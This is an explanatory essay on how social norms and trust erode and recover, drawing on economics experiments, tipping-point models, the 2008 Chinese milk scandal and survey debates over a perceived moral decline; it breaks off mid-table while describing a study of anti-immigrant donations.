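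People's values stay constant in the example, but the group has no better equilibrium to return to because only a contribution of zero can sustain itself. Reassuring the players would raise contributions for a few rounds before contributions fell again. A norm that has lasted for generations must rest on more than this kind of goodwill, such as full matching, a strict minority or the threat of punishment. If that support disappears, the laboratory pattern is a reasonable guide to what follows.

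In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), the economist James Andreoni tested another explanation, that players gradually learn that keeping their money pays best. He had groups of five play ten rounds, then unexpectedly announced that the game would start again. Contributions went back up to roughly their early level in groups whose members stayed together, while in groups that he reshuffled every round the rise was smaller and brief. If players had stopped giving because they had learned that it doesn't pay, a restart would have given them no reason to begin again.

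Because of this restart effect, low contributions in round ten are poor evidence that people have stopped caring. They may still have been willing to cooperate and taken the restart as a sign that others would be too. Another possible explanation is the far-sighted free riders Alger mentions, who contribute early to keep conditional cooperators giving and stop near the end. A restart gives them a reason to contribute again, especially in groups that stay together. In either case, the players' preferences may not have changed, but the restart effect doesn't show how many players were generous.

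### Copying bad examples and ignoring good ones

In a public goods game, anyone who keeps contributing while others stop loses money to them. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) tested whether a norm would erode without this financial motive. They gave each of 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania 100 units, worth $10, and gave the same amount to a charity the student had chosen. The student could give units to the charity, take units from it or leave the split alone. No student's choice affected another student's money. In separate surveys, people considered taking from the charity inappropriate, but between 42% and 45% of the students did so in the first round.

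The students then made the same choice 19 more times in groups of two or four. Some learned nothing about the rest of their group. Others saw what each member had given or taken. The remaining students also saw whether each member had correctly answered a quiz question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. The researchers meant the quiz answers to create social proximity, a sense of having something in common.

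| Change or response, in units | No information | Others' choices | Others' choices and quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the charity's balance from the first round | −4.9 | −21.9 | −7.5 |
| Response to each unit that others took | none | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Response to each unit that others gave | none | none | +0.20 |
| Change among students who gave at first | −13.1 | −51.2 | −21.7 |
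| Change among students who left the split alone at first | −13.0 | −30.8 | −20.1 |
| Change among students who took at first | +4.4 | −3.8 | +6.9 |

Students who saw only their group's choices followed bad examples and ignored good ones. When they also saw the quiz answers, they followed both, and most of the erosion disappeared. Nearly all of the decline came from people who had complied with the norm, as a threshold model would predict, since those who took from the start had little room to get worse. In an additional experiment, the researchers found evidence that seeing others take made people see taking as less inappropriate. Violations can therefore weaken normative expectations as well as empirical ones.

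The benefit of social proximity is less certain than the erosion. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that any extra information on the screen might have had the same effect, and that they would have needed another group, shown randomly assigned quiz results, to rule this out. Still, the charity's balance fell by 12.5 units in groups split evenly between right and wrong answers to the baseball question and by only 5.7 in groups whose members all answered alike, which supports their interpretation. In 71 of the 78 uniform groups, every member got the question wrong.

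People do not always copy bad examples more readily than good ones. Desmet and Engel found the reverse with an arbitrary rule. Breaking a norm against taking from a charity, by contrast, earns money, and a bad example may serve as an excuse. If so, the norms most at risk are those that are costly to follow, among people who see each other's conduct but feel no connection to one another.

### What people conclude from silence

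People learn their neighbours' standards largely by watching how they react when someone misbehaves. In *Declining Moral Standards and the Role of Law*, Mialon models what happens when witnesses stay silent and others read their silence as consent. Someone tempted to commit an offence weighs the gain against their own guilt, the condemnation they expect and any legal penalty. If they go ahead, each witness either condemns the act or says nothing. Witnesses feel guilty if they keep quiet, but speaking up is hard, and harder still alone. Nobody knows whether they live in a strict society or a lax one, so they judge by how many people have spoken up before.

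Suppose ten people witness a theft. The penalty for speaking up is 10, minus 1 for every other person who speaks. In a strict town, one witness is a zealot who always speaks, seven are moderates who feel guilt of 5 if they stay silent, and two don't care. A lax town has one zealot, one moderate and eight who don't care. If the moderates are 80% sure that their town is strict, each expects an average of 5.8 others to speak. The expected penalty for speaking is then 4.2, which is less than the guilt of staying silent, so every moderate speaks.

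One day most of the moderates happen not to see a theft, and only two people object. If a response this weak is three times as likely in a lax town as in a strict one, the moderates' confidence that their town is strict falls from 80% to 57%. They now expect only about 4.4 others to speak, which raises the expected downside of objecting to about 5.6, so next time all seven moderates keep quiet. Thieves notice and steal more. From then on only the zealot objects, even though seven people in ten still hate theft and all still think their town is probably strict.

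Mialon goes further and argues that people can grow increasingly certain that society is lax, even when most of them hold strong moral values. Each weak response lowers expectations, which makes the next response weaker still. This happens only if observers take silence too literally. Once the moderates in the example have gone quiet, a strict town and a lax town look the same, so anyone who understood this would learn nothing more from the silence. Their confidence would stay at 57%, although the norm against theft would still have lost its enforcement. People who forget how cautious everyone has become will keep counting each silence as new evidence. That mistake is plausible and would produce pluralistic ignorance, but Mialon's paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether people make it.

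Legal sanctions slow a norm's decline because a fine deters some thieves even when they expect none of their neighbours to object. With fewer thefts, people less often see others stay silent, so pessimism spreads more slowly. In Mialon's model, people also take the absence of crime as a sign that standards are high, which makes potential offenders expect more condemnation. This happens even in a lax society, where the law makes standards look higher than they are.

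The law's protection depends on enforcement. Mialon cites figures from an American shoplifting-prevention association showing that shops catch a thief in about one of every 48 thefts and call the police half the time, so a shoplifter faces the police about once in 96 thefts. Enforcement also relies on victims and witnesses to report crimes and give evidence, which they are less likely to do if they expect no support from their neighbours. As moral standards appear to fall, enforcement therefore weakens and the law does less to slow the decline.

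## Why does trust collapse quickly and recover slowly?

When witnesses stop objecting to theft, stealing brings less shame, and more people steal. *When is Trust Robust?* (Anderlini, Samuelson and Terlizzese, 2024) builds this feedback between shame and cheating into a model of trade. In the model, it usually takes a much bigger shock to return a society to high trust than to push it into low trust, especially when hardly anyone is a hardened cheat.

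### A model in which shame depends on who else cheats

Two traders meet once, and one of them proposes a joint deal of size *x*. Each earns *x* if the partner is honest, but a partner who cheats takes the whole 2*x*. A share *q* of people are scoundrels, who cheat at every opportunity. Nobody can tell them apart from ordinary people, who weigh the gain from cheating against guilt and public disapproval.

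Private guilt, *z*, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 in a given deal. It is low when someone has a pressing reason to cheat, like a driver with chest pains who cuts into traffic on the way to hospital. Bystanders are willing to excuse people with good reasons, but they can't see anyone's reasons. They therefore punish a cheat in proportion to the chance that the cheat is a scoundrel. If a share *s* of ordinary people cheat, the social cost of cheating is

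*f*(*s*) = *θq* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

where *θ* is the cost to someone whom everyone takes for a scoundrel.

An ordinary partner cheats if 2*x* − *z* − *f*(*s*) is more than *x*, that is, if *z* is less than *x* − *f*(*s*). Because *z* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of ordinary people who cheat on an offer of *x* is *x* − *f*(*s*). The proposer earns *x* with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *x* + *f*(*s*)), and so does best by offering (1 + *f*(*s*))/2. Subtracting *f*(*s*) from that offer gives the share who cheat on it, (1 − *f*(*s*))/2. If *f*(*s*) is above 1, the proposer can safely offer more, and raises the offer to *f*(*s*), the largest that tempts nobody. The society is in equilibrium when the share who cheat is the share everyone expects:

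*s* = the larger of 0 and (1 − *f*(*s*))/2

When some ordinary people cheat, this is the same as the paper's own condition, *f*(*s*) = 1 − 2*s*.

Suppose *θ* is 2 and 5% of people are scoundrels. In the good equilibrium, no ordinary person cheats, so every cheat is a scoundrel, the social cost is 2, and nobody else is tempted. The other solutions satisfy 1.9*s*² − 0.85*s* + 0.05 = 0. They are a tipping point at about 7% and a bad equilibrium at about 38%. If people believe that fewer than 7% of ordinary people cheat, even fewer will, and the belief falls towards zero. If they believe that slightly more than 7% cheat, the true figure is higher still, and the belief climbs towards 38%.

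In the good equilibrium, proposers offer 2 and earn 1.9 on average after losses to scoundrels. In the bad one, they offer 0.62 and earn 0.37. An ordinary partner earns 2 in the good equilibrium and never more than 1 in the bad one. The bad equilibrium is a coordination failure because all ordinary people would prefer the good one, which is possible with the same preferences. People feel as much guilt as before, but society now accepts the most pressing 38% of excuses instead of none. If a survey asked whether it is acceptable to jump a queue when late for work, the answers might reflect this shift, and researchers might mistake it for a change of values.

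The model also produces hysteresis. Suppose neighbours become reluctant to shame anyone for a while, so that *θ* drops from 2 to 0.9. The good equilibrium disappears, and about 45% of ordinary people cheat. When neighbours are willing to shame people again and *θ* returns to 2, cheating falls only to 38%.

### Why fewer scoundrels make trust more fragile

The next table applies the formula to societies with different numbers of scoundrels, keeping *θ* at 2.

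| Scoundrels | Tipping point (ordinary people cheating) | Ordinary people who cheat in the bad equilibrium | All cheats, bad equilibrium | All cheats, good equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| 5% | 7% | 38% | 41% | 5% |
| 7% | 13% | 30% | 35% | 7% |
| 10% | none | no bad equilibrium | no bad equilibrium | 10% |

A society with few scoundrels has the least cheating while trust is high, but it is also the easiest to tip into low trust. Suppose a rumour convinces everyone that 3% of ordinary people have started to cheat. Where 5% of people are scoundrels, a cheat still has a 64% chance of being one. The social cost of cheating is 1.27, nobody new is tempted, and the rumour fades. Where only 2% are scoundrels, the same rumour lowers that chance to 40% and the social cost to 0.81, so 9.5% of ordinary people cheat. If everyone then expects the level of cheating they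 have just seen, the share rises to 32%, then 44%, and finally 46%. This happens because bystanders had been treating every cheat as a scoundrel, and when scoundrels are rare, a few ordinary cheats are enough to make that inference unreliable.

Once 46% of people in the society cheat, a campaign that persuades everyone that only 5% of ordinary people cheat reduces cheating only briefly. The share who cheat falls to 21% in the next round, then rises to 41% in the one after. For the recovery to last, people would have to believe that the figure was below about 2%.

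In a society stuck in the bad equilibrium, total cheating falls as the number of scoundrels rises, because ordinary people become more afraid of being mistaken for scoundrels. When scoundrels pass 7.9% of the population, the bad equilibrium disappears and total cheating drops from about 27% to 8%.

Thieves had the opposite effect on the honest community described earlier, whose members gave up honesty because they expected to be cheated. In this model, the person tempted to cheat moves last and cannot be cheated in turn, so scoundrels affect the temptation only through shame. In most real markets both sides risk being cheated, so extra scoundrels would do harm as well as good. The argument also assumes that everyone knows how many scoundrels there are. People's beliefs about that number are what protect trust, so a group that wrongly thought scoundrels were common would be just as safe.

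In the model, beliefs adjust at the same speed in both directions, so recovery is not inherently slow. With 10% scoundrels, the share of ordinary people who cheat falls from 38% to 27%, 21%, 16%, 8% and then zero in successive rounds, about as fast as the collapse above. Collapse and recovery differ in how large a shock it takes to start them. Anderlini, Samuelson and Terlizzese expect that in reality people notice a betrayal in a trusting society more readily than an honest act in a distrustful one. That would make high trust even more fragile, but they did not model it.

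### Why a few newcomers can upset high trust

A rumour changes everyone's beliefs slightly, whereas migration or a merger between two firms can bring in a few people with very different beliefs. *When is Trust Robust?* reports that, with *θ* = 2 and 5% scoundrels, a high-trust society collapses if 11.8% of the population are newcomers who have the same values as everyone else but are used to low trust.

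The damage occurs because residents make generous offers to newcomers who expect little penalty for cheating. A resident who expects honesty offers a deal of size 2. A newcomer who thinks cheating is common expects a social penalty of only 0.24. Even the greatest possible guilt raises the total penalty to just 1.24, less than the 2 gained by cheating. At first, every newcomer cheats every resident they deal with, which alone puts cheating among ordinary people at about 11%, above the 7% tipping point. Newcomers meanwhile find residents more honest than they expected and start to adjust, so total cheating falls for a time and the newcomers would appear to be assimilating. But the residents are also revising their beliefs, and cheating eventually rises again and settles at 38%.

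In the model, the outcome depends only on the mix of high-trust and low-trust people, regardless of who was there first. A low-trust society would therefore need high-trust newcomers to outnumber its residents by more than seven to one before it recovered. The small basin of attraction around high trust explains only part of this imbalance. Even when the economists set the number of scoundrels so that the tipping point lay halfway between the two equilibria, an influx of less than 40% was enough to destroy high trust. A little extra cheating steeply reduces shame in a trusting society, but a little extra honesty hardly increases it in a distrustful one.

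These results assume that the newcomers all arrive at once and deal with everyone at random. Anderlini, Samuelson and Terlizzese expect that a society could absorb more newcomers if they came slowly enough for earlier arrivals to adjust. Newcomers who dealt mostly with one another would also receive fewer generous offers that they could exploit, but they would have less chance to learn that the residents are honest.

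### Offers at the edge of temptation

*Equilibrium trust* (Anderlini and Terlizzese, 2017) sets out an earlier model that gives another reason why bad news might matter more than good news. The model has no scoundrels, but some people feel more guilt than others, and the social penalty for cheating rises in proportion to the share of people who are honest.

Suppose 60% of people have a guilt of 0.8 and the rest have a guilt of 0.2, and each person's cost of cheating is the average of their guilt and the share of people who are honest. In one equilibrium, everyone is honest. Cheating would cost the low-guilt group 0.6, so proposers offer 0.6, the most that this group will honour. In another equilibrium, the low-guilt group cheats. Cheating would cost the others 0.7, so proposers offer 0.7 and accept that four deals in ten will fail.

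In each of them, proposers have raised their offers until the least scrupulous of the honest people are only just willing to stay honest. Even a small loss of confidence makes these people cheat, at least until offers come down. A small gain in confidence changes nothing, because those who cheat still gain too much from it to stop. This asymmetry appears however many kinds of people there are, provided they fall into distinct groups rather than varying continuously. Anderlini and Terlizzese treat the asymmetry as suggestive.

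They also propose a test for whether two societies differ only in their equilibrium, and not in their values or circumstances. In the example, individual deals are larger under low trust (0.7 against 0.6), although the value of completed deals is smaller (0.42 against 0.6). They prove that this always holds in their model when the two societies differ only in their equilibrium. So if the more trusting society has larger deals, the two must also differ in their values or circumstances. If it has smaller deals, the test is inconclusive.

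The later model reverses this pattern. Proposers offer 2 under high trust and 0.62 under low trust, even though their values are identical. Larger deals in the more trusting society would therefore rule out a coordination failure under the earlier model but fit one under the later model. The test works only if what people lose by cheating rises less than proportionally with the share of honest people, and researchers would have to establish that separately before using the test.

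Both models usually assume that people feel no worse about cheating on a large deal than on a small one. Anderlini and Terlizzese also checked what happens when people feel worse about cheating on larger deals. If this discomfort grows more slowly than the size of the deal, both equilibria can still exist. If it grows faster, a large enough offer tempts nobody to cheat, and when offers can be that large, full trust is the only equilibrium. The theory therefore applies to situations where people are more tempted to cheat on larger deals.

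Recovery may also be slow to appear when fines replace shame. If inspectors can catch only a fixed number of cheats, each cheat is safer when there are many others. In the example, 40% of people go on cheating until inspectors can catch 28% of the population. Beyond that point, the low-trust equilibrium no longer exists. An official who judged the inspectors by the number of cheats would see no progress until just before the problem disappeared.

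### Distrust that a generation inherits

In the models so far, a society that changed its beliefs overnight would recover overnight. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) explains why this may be impossible when people have track records. Customers know only part of each supplier's record, so they also judge suppliers by the group they belong to. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who stay honest only if a good reputation is worth more than the gain from cheating.

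In an example that meets Tirole's conditions, there are 100 suppliers, of whom 40 are honest, 10 are dishonest and 50 are opportunists. Each year one in ten leaves, and a newcomer of the same type replaces them. If a supplier has ever cheated, a customer has a 50% chance of finding out. Customers give valuable work only to suppliers who seem at least 80% likely to behave honestly. While the opportunists behave honestly, so do 94% of all suppliers with no known offence, which is enough for everyone in that group to get valuable work.

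One year, an unusual temptation leads all the opportunists to cheat. They keep cheating after the temptation disappears because their stained records leave them too little to protect. Even if every new opportunist is honest, only 62% of the suppliers with no known offence are honest the next year. This share is still 79% in the seventh year and reaches 81% in the eighth.

A newcomer faces seven years of suspicion for something other people did. Suppose valuable work is worth an extra 1 a year, cheating brings in 0.3 a year, and each year counts for 80% of the one before. Cheating through the seven years is worth about 1.19. The work the newcomer would lose to a bad record from the eighth year onwards is worth at most 0.52. So the newcomer cheats, the number of bad records stays the same, and the next newcomer faces another seven years. The corruption continues long after everyone involved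 in the original scandal has gone.

A brief crackdown fails for the same reason. If the authorities make cheating impossible for one year, newcomers still face six years of suspicion, so they cheat once the crackdown ends. With these numbers, a two-year crackdown would also fail. After three years, cheating is no longer their only rational choice, but they may still cheat.

Tirole's trap is not strictly a coordination failure, because immediately after the scandal cheating pays for a newcomer even if all the other newcomers are honest. Reassuring them about one another would therefore achieve nothing. The newcomers have the same values as their predecessors, but the stained records have changed their circumstances. Tirole distinguishes a collective reputation from a norm and from a convention, and the 1996 version traces stereotypes to a group's history rather than to a choice among several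 equilibria. Tirole suggests that a firm with a bad name may be able to recover only by dismissing its whole workforce, including the honest workers.

In the model, records are harsher than they usually are. Customers never forget an offence, and they can't tell newcomers from veterans. If newcomers could prove that they were new, they would not inherit the suspicion. Tirole acknowledges that if evidence faded, a person who had once cheated might find it worthwhile to become honest again.

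### The Chinese milk scandal

In 2008, Chinese consumers learned that suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to diluted milk so it would pass protein tests. The contamination affected about 300,000 infants and put 54,000 of them in hospital, according to *Mistrust and Long-term Impacts of Quality Shock* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Officials attributed six deaths to it. Inspectors found melamine in the products of 51 firms. By December the government had recalled the products and declared the problem solved, and inspections have found no illegal additives in dairy products since.

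Consumers nevertheless avoided domestic dairy. The average person consumed 8.38 kg of dairy products in 2007 and 7.13 kg in 2013, while imports rose from 0.29 kg to 1.32 kg per person. Sun and colleagues compared dairy imports with other imports to separate the scandal's effect from growth in incomes and trade. They estimate that the scandal had raised the value of dairy imports by 91% by 2013, and by 156% over the period to 2020. Buyers switched even though imported products cost at least 40% more.

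Surveys from 2005, 2007 and 2013 suggest that imports rose because of distrust. Confidence in food safety fell more among people who lived near the firms with contaminated products. There was no such pattern in confidence about traffic, medical care, property or personal safety, so a general loss of trust is an unlikely explanation. The paper reporting these results is an unfinished draft with provisional percentages, but the rise in imports is too large to depend on the exact figures.

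Foreign buyers also punished firms that had done nothing wrong. In *Collective Reputation in Trade*, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019) found that export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national trend, and that the effect on other dairy firms was 64% as large. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms. The damage to other firms was smaller in countries where people had better information about who was involved, and new exporters suffered more than established ones.

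This fits Tirole's account of how a group's reputation affects its members. Buyers judged a firm by its group when they knew little about the firm itself, and a new firm had no record of its own to counter the scandal. The cleared firms' experience also shows why official assurances may fail, since buyers who doubt the producers may doubt the inspectors too.

Distrust in China seems to have persisted for a different reason, though. Tirole's newcomers do cheat, so the distrust they meet is justified. Anderlini, Samuelson and Terlizzese likewise assume that beliefs move towards what people do. Chinese parents remained distrustful for years although inspectors found no further adulteration. Parents can't test milk at home, and those who buy foreign formula learn nothing about the domestic kind, so a mistaken belief could survive indefinitely. They may also have worried about other hazards, or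 reasonably suspected that inspectors would miss the next additive as they had missed melamine.

The case is a weaker test of the tipping point. It provides good evidence of what buyers believed and did after the scandal, but none of what milk suppliers believed about one another before it. Adulteration may have spread because each supplier thought the others were doing it, or simply because it was profitable and the protein test was easy to fool.

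A scandal does not always leave lasting distrust. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to cheating on diesel emissions tests, other German carmakers lost about 105,000 sales in the United States, according to *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019). Yet Sun and colleagues report that Volkswagen's own brands had recovered by 2017. They credit stricter regulation in developed countries, which gives buyers reason to believe that a firm has really changed. That is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways. The emissions cheating had not put American drivers' children in hospital, and those drivers could check a new Volkswagen's price and performance directly.

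## Has there been a moral decline to explain?

It is much harder to establish whether people in general have become less honest or kind than to establish that suppliers cheated in the milk scandal, where inspectors found the melamine. If people haven't changed in this way, there is no lost norm for a coordination failure to explain, and the belief in a decline is mistaken. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) argued in *The illusion of moral decline* that it is mistaken. They have strong evidence that people believe in a decline but weaker evidence that none has happened.

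### Seventy years of complaints

Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was changing. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined. On 58 similar questions from 59 other countries, the figure was 86%. Americans did make exceptions, and 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved.

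The psychologists then asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Older people reported a larger total decline than younger people, but only because they had lived through more years. Participants blamed the decline both on individuals getting worse and on new generations being worse than the old ones.

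To check whether morality had declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for survey questions about the present, such as whether most people try to be helpful, or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. They found 107 that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been falling for decades, these ratings should have fallen too. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Surveys of another 7.4 million people outside the United States gave a similar result.

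One proposed explanation for why people perceive a moral decline combines two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. Suppose people behave equally well every year, but bad news leads them to rate the present 4.4. Ten years later, the bad news has faded from memory, so they rate that same year 4.8 and the new present 4.4. They perceive a decline even though their ratings of the present never change.

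If this is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, because they hear plenty of good about them. Participants did say that individuals in general had become worse between 2005 and 2020, but that the individuals they knew personally had become better. The illusion should also weaken for the years before people were born, which they can't remember. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* (2024) tested this second prediction again with new participants and got nearly the same results.

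| Change in the average rating of people | Original study (387 participants) | Replication (533 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before the participant's birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to today | −0.68 | −0.73 |

People evidently think the decline began around the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The replication covered only this study, and it is not evidence about whether morality has declined.

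### How flat are the ratings?

One of the objections the blogger Scott Alexander raised in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is that the share of variation explained by the year makes large changes look small. If the share of people who answer yes to a question falls steadily from 45% to 30% over fifty years of surveys, a third of the yes answers disappear. Yet the year explains only about 0.8% of the variation, because people differ far more from one another in any given year than the average differs from year to year. Alexander found 0.8% listed for a question about trusting other people. On an evenly split question, a steady change of 17 points would explain less than 1%, so Mastroianni and Gilbert's result rules out a collapse but not a substantial decline.

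The period is also short. Alexander reports that most of the questions about present conduct and experience cover roughly 2000 to 2015, but people who miss a more moral past usually have an earlier time in mind.

Opinions can also be a poor guide to conduct. The share of Americans afraid to walk alone near home at night was 34% in the 1960s and 37% recently, although by Alexander's figures violent crime is now about 2.5 times as high. Many people had moved to safer suburbs in between. Crime is also an imperfect measure of everyday morality, and it has fallen since 1990. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite one direct measure of conduct, an analysis showing that cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments rose between 1956 and 2017, though most people they asked thought it had fallen. This is good evidence that people are wrong about how strangers behave in a laboratory, but that behaviour is quite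 different from everyday conduct such as helping a neighbour.

Alexander's other main objection is that people may judge others by the standards they learned as children. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that being moral meant going to church and not having sex before marriage. By 2020, American church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%. This person would be right that people follow the morality of 1940 less than they used to. But this would be a change of values, since people who see nothing wrong with premarital sex aren't waiting for others to give it up first.

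In *Open Thread 283*, Alexander conceded that Mastroianni had already explained elsewhere that the research was about kindness and honesty, but maintained that the paper implied something broader. Gallup (2023) gives some support to the narrower reading. When Gallup asked Americans in 2012 and 2022 to name the main problem with the country's moral values, the most common answer was how people treat one another. But Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to mention a lack of consideration, so the two groups may have different declines in mind.

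Alexander points out that even the word "kind" may change its meaning. Mastroianni and Gilbert answer that letting a stranger go ahead in a queue means the same as it did ten years ago, and people report doing it just as often. This is convincing for the years these questions cover. Alexander also argued that childhood standards explain why participants rated people living 40 years before the participants were born slightly lower than people living 20 years before. But the two ratings were practically equivalent in the replication, so the small difference is no reason to prefer this explanation.

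### Did opinion worsen in the 1960s?

Mastroianni and Gilbert also concluded that Americans have reported moral decline at the same rate for seventy years. The sociologist David Weakliem disputes this in *Bad to worse?* (2026). The 177 survey items include more than 70 different questions, and their analysis ignores which question each survey asked. If pollsters gradually switched to questions that tend to get more positive answers, opinion could worsen on every question while the average stayed level.

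Weakliem could not rerun the analysis because the data are not public, but examined two questions that pollsters asked often. Satisfaction with the country's direction on morals and ethics clearly fell, while answers about whether moral values were getting better or worse showed no clear trend.

An earlier post, *Out of the file drawer, part 1* (2022), followed a smaller set of questions back to 1949, comparing answers only to the same question over time. Opinion worsened in the 1960s, partly recovered, worsened again into the 1990s and then roughly levelled off. In 1952, 47% of Americans thought people led lives as honest and moral as they used to, and 46% disagreed. The figures were 39% and 52% in 1965, and 30% and 66% in 1976. The share who thought life was getting worse in terms of honesty rose from 36% in 1960 to 61% in 1968.

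The exact timing is uncertain because there are only 35 readings over half a century. But a permanent quirk of memory can't by itself explain why a belief became so much more common within a decade. People's conduct, the news they saw, or their standards may have changed in the 1960s, but we can't determine which from these surveys.

### Fewer Americans say that most people can be trusted

Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked American adults whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful with them. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. A Pew Research Center poll in 2023–24 also found 34%. *The Long Retreat of Trust* puts the General Social Survey figure for 2024 at 24.8%, but the survey stopped relying mostly on face-to-face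 interviews after 2018, so its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

The fall in Americans' trust in one another seems to have paused, at least when surveys offer the blunter alternative that most people can't be trusted. On that question, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that 52% chose trust in 2018 and 55% in 2025. With similar wording, Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026) found 54% in 2026 and between 51% and 55% in every year since 2021. Yet 82% of Marquette's respondents in June 2026 said that Americans' trust in one another was shrinking, which is true of the past fifty years but not of the past five. Americans' confidence in one another's political judgement may still be falling. Scribner's *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (2026) reports that 51% trust the public's judgement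 about democracy, down from 54% in 2024.

There is no general loss of trust across the modern world to explain, because trust has risen in several other countries. Silver and colleagues cite World Values Survey figures showing that it rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), the share of people who trust others ranged from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden. That share had risen since 2020 by 13 points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, and fallen by 6 in France.

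The American fall came largely from new generations replacing old ones. The Marquette figures show how far apart the generations are.

| Year of birth | Most people can be trusted, 2021 | Most people can be trusted, 2026 | Most people would take advantage of you, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 72% | 77% | 40% |
| 1960s | 60% | 63% | 55% |
| 1970s | 59% | 55% | 58% |
| 1980s | 46% | 45% | 61% |
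| 1990s | 40% | 43% | 70% |
| 2000s | 23% | 35% | 72% |

Replacing a tenth of all adults, taken from the oldest group, with members of the youngest would lower national trust by about four points, even if nobody changed their mind. Heavy social media use does not explain the gap between the age groups, since it has no consistent relation to trust within each generation. When Pew asked the same 4,451 people in 2020 and 2025, 14% had gained trust and 11% had lost it.

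People did change their minds in earlier decades, though. *Age, period and cohort effects on social capital* found that trust also fell considerably from one period to the next between 1972 and 2010. *Re-thinking the decline in trust* found both a sharp fall over time and a gap between generations among white Americans, but neither among black Americans, whose trust is much lower on average. The exact split between changes over time and differences between generations depends on assumptions. A person's age is the current year minus their birth year, so a survey can't fully separate the effects of age, period and generation. For example, the rise among the youngest group since 2021 may mean that trust grows as people settle into adult life, or it may reflect new members, since those born after 2003 were too young to take part in 2021.

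A fall in trust is a fall in empirical expectations. It doesn't show that people value honesty less or have become less honest. It does fit one part of the coordination account, though trust fell differently in the market, where established traders lost confidence after hearing a rumour. Most of the pessimists here seem to have arrived with low expectations, like the newcomers who disrupt high trust in Anderlini, Samuelson and Terlizzese's model.

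### Can a false belief in decline come true?

A false belief in decline can cause a real one, as the rumour about short weight did, but only if it lowers expectations past people's thresholds. Suppose a trader gives full weight as long as at least two-thirds of partners are honest. If this trader thinks honesty has dropped from 99% to 85%, they believe in a steep decline but still deal honestly. A second trader with the same threshold, who thinks only 60% of partners have ever been honest, believes in no decline and cheats. A poll that asked only whether morality is getting worse would pick out the first trader as the danger, although only the second cheats. When thresholds vary, however, even a slight loss of confidence may be enough to start the norm's collapse.

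Most Americans have told pollsters for seventy years that morality is declining. If believing this reliably made it true, reports of everyday conduct should have worsened much more than they have. One likely reason they haven't is that people are gloomiest about those they don't know. In the Marquette poll, 59% said that most people would take advantage of them given the chance, yet 79% trusted their co-workers and 72% trusted someone they recognised from the neighbourhood. Only 34% trusted a stranger who starts a conversation. Colleagues and neighbours see one another often enough to correct a false rumour. Norms among strangers are more vulnerable to this pessimism, because people who expect the worst may avoid the encounters that would prove them wrong.

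Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people underestimate how willing strangers are to help, so they don't ask and never find out. Their study did not test whether believing in moral decline changes how anyone behaves. Silver and colleagues report that 82% of people who trust others would take in a neighbour's post or water their plants, compared with 67% of those who don't. But helpful people may trust others because they assume others are like them, or because they live in places where neighbours are kind.

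The experiments by Bicchieri and her colleagues come closer, since participants' generosity depended on what they learned about others' choices. But those participants received specific information about people in the same situation as themselves, and a vague belief that the country is in moral decline may have much less effect. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people that ratings of their contemporaries have barely changed, leaving others with their usual belief in decline, and comparing how honestly the two groups deal with strangers.

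## How can a coordination failure be told from a change of values?

Trust surveys measure what people expect of one another, but those expectations can be low whether or not values have changed. Behavior can also look the same in both cases. Suppose every trader in two markets gives short weight, but the traders' reluctance to cheat an honest partner is still 1.5 in the first market and has fallen to 0.5 in the second. A visitor would see no difference, although only the traders in the first market would give full weight if guaranteed an honest partner.

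Nobody can give a whole society such a guarantee, so researchers instead look for situations that change what people expect, or who can see them, but not their values.

### Conduct in private and in public

If people keep a norm mainly because they fear disapproval, they will break it more often when nobody can see them. If they then come to expect less disapproval, their public conduct should change while their private conduct stays the same. If their values change instead, both should change.

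Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, applied this reasoning to the American norm against expressing hostility to immigrants. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. They told half of them that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both statements were true, but they gave the two groups different impressions of local opinion.

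They then offered each participant an extra dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to the participant, to the Federation for American Immigration Reform. The offer described the group's aim of reducing immigration and quoted its founder's view that the country needs a clear European-American majority. They told half the participants that a website would report only overall percentages, and told the other half that it would show individual decisions, hinting that their names might appear too.

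| What participants learned | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
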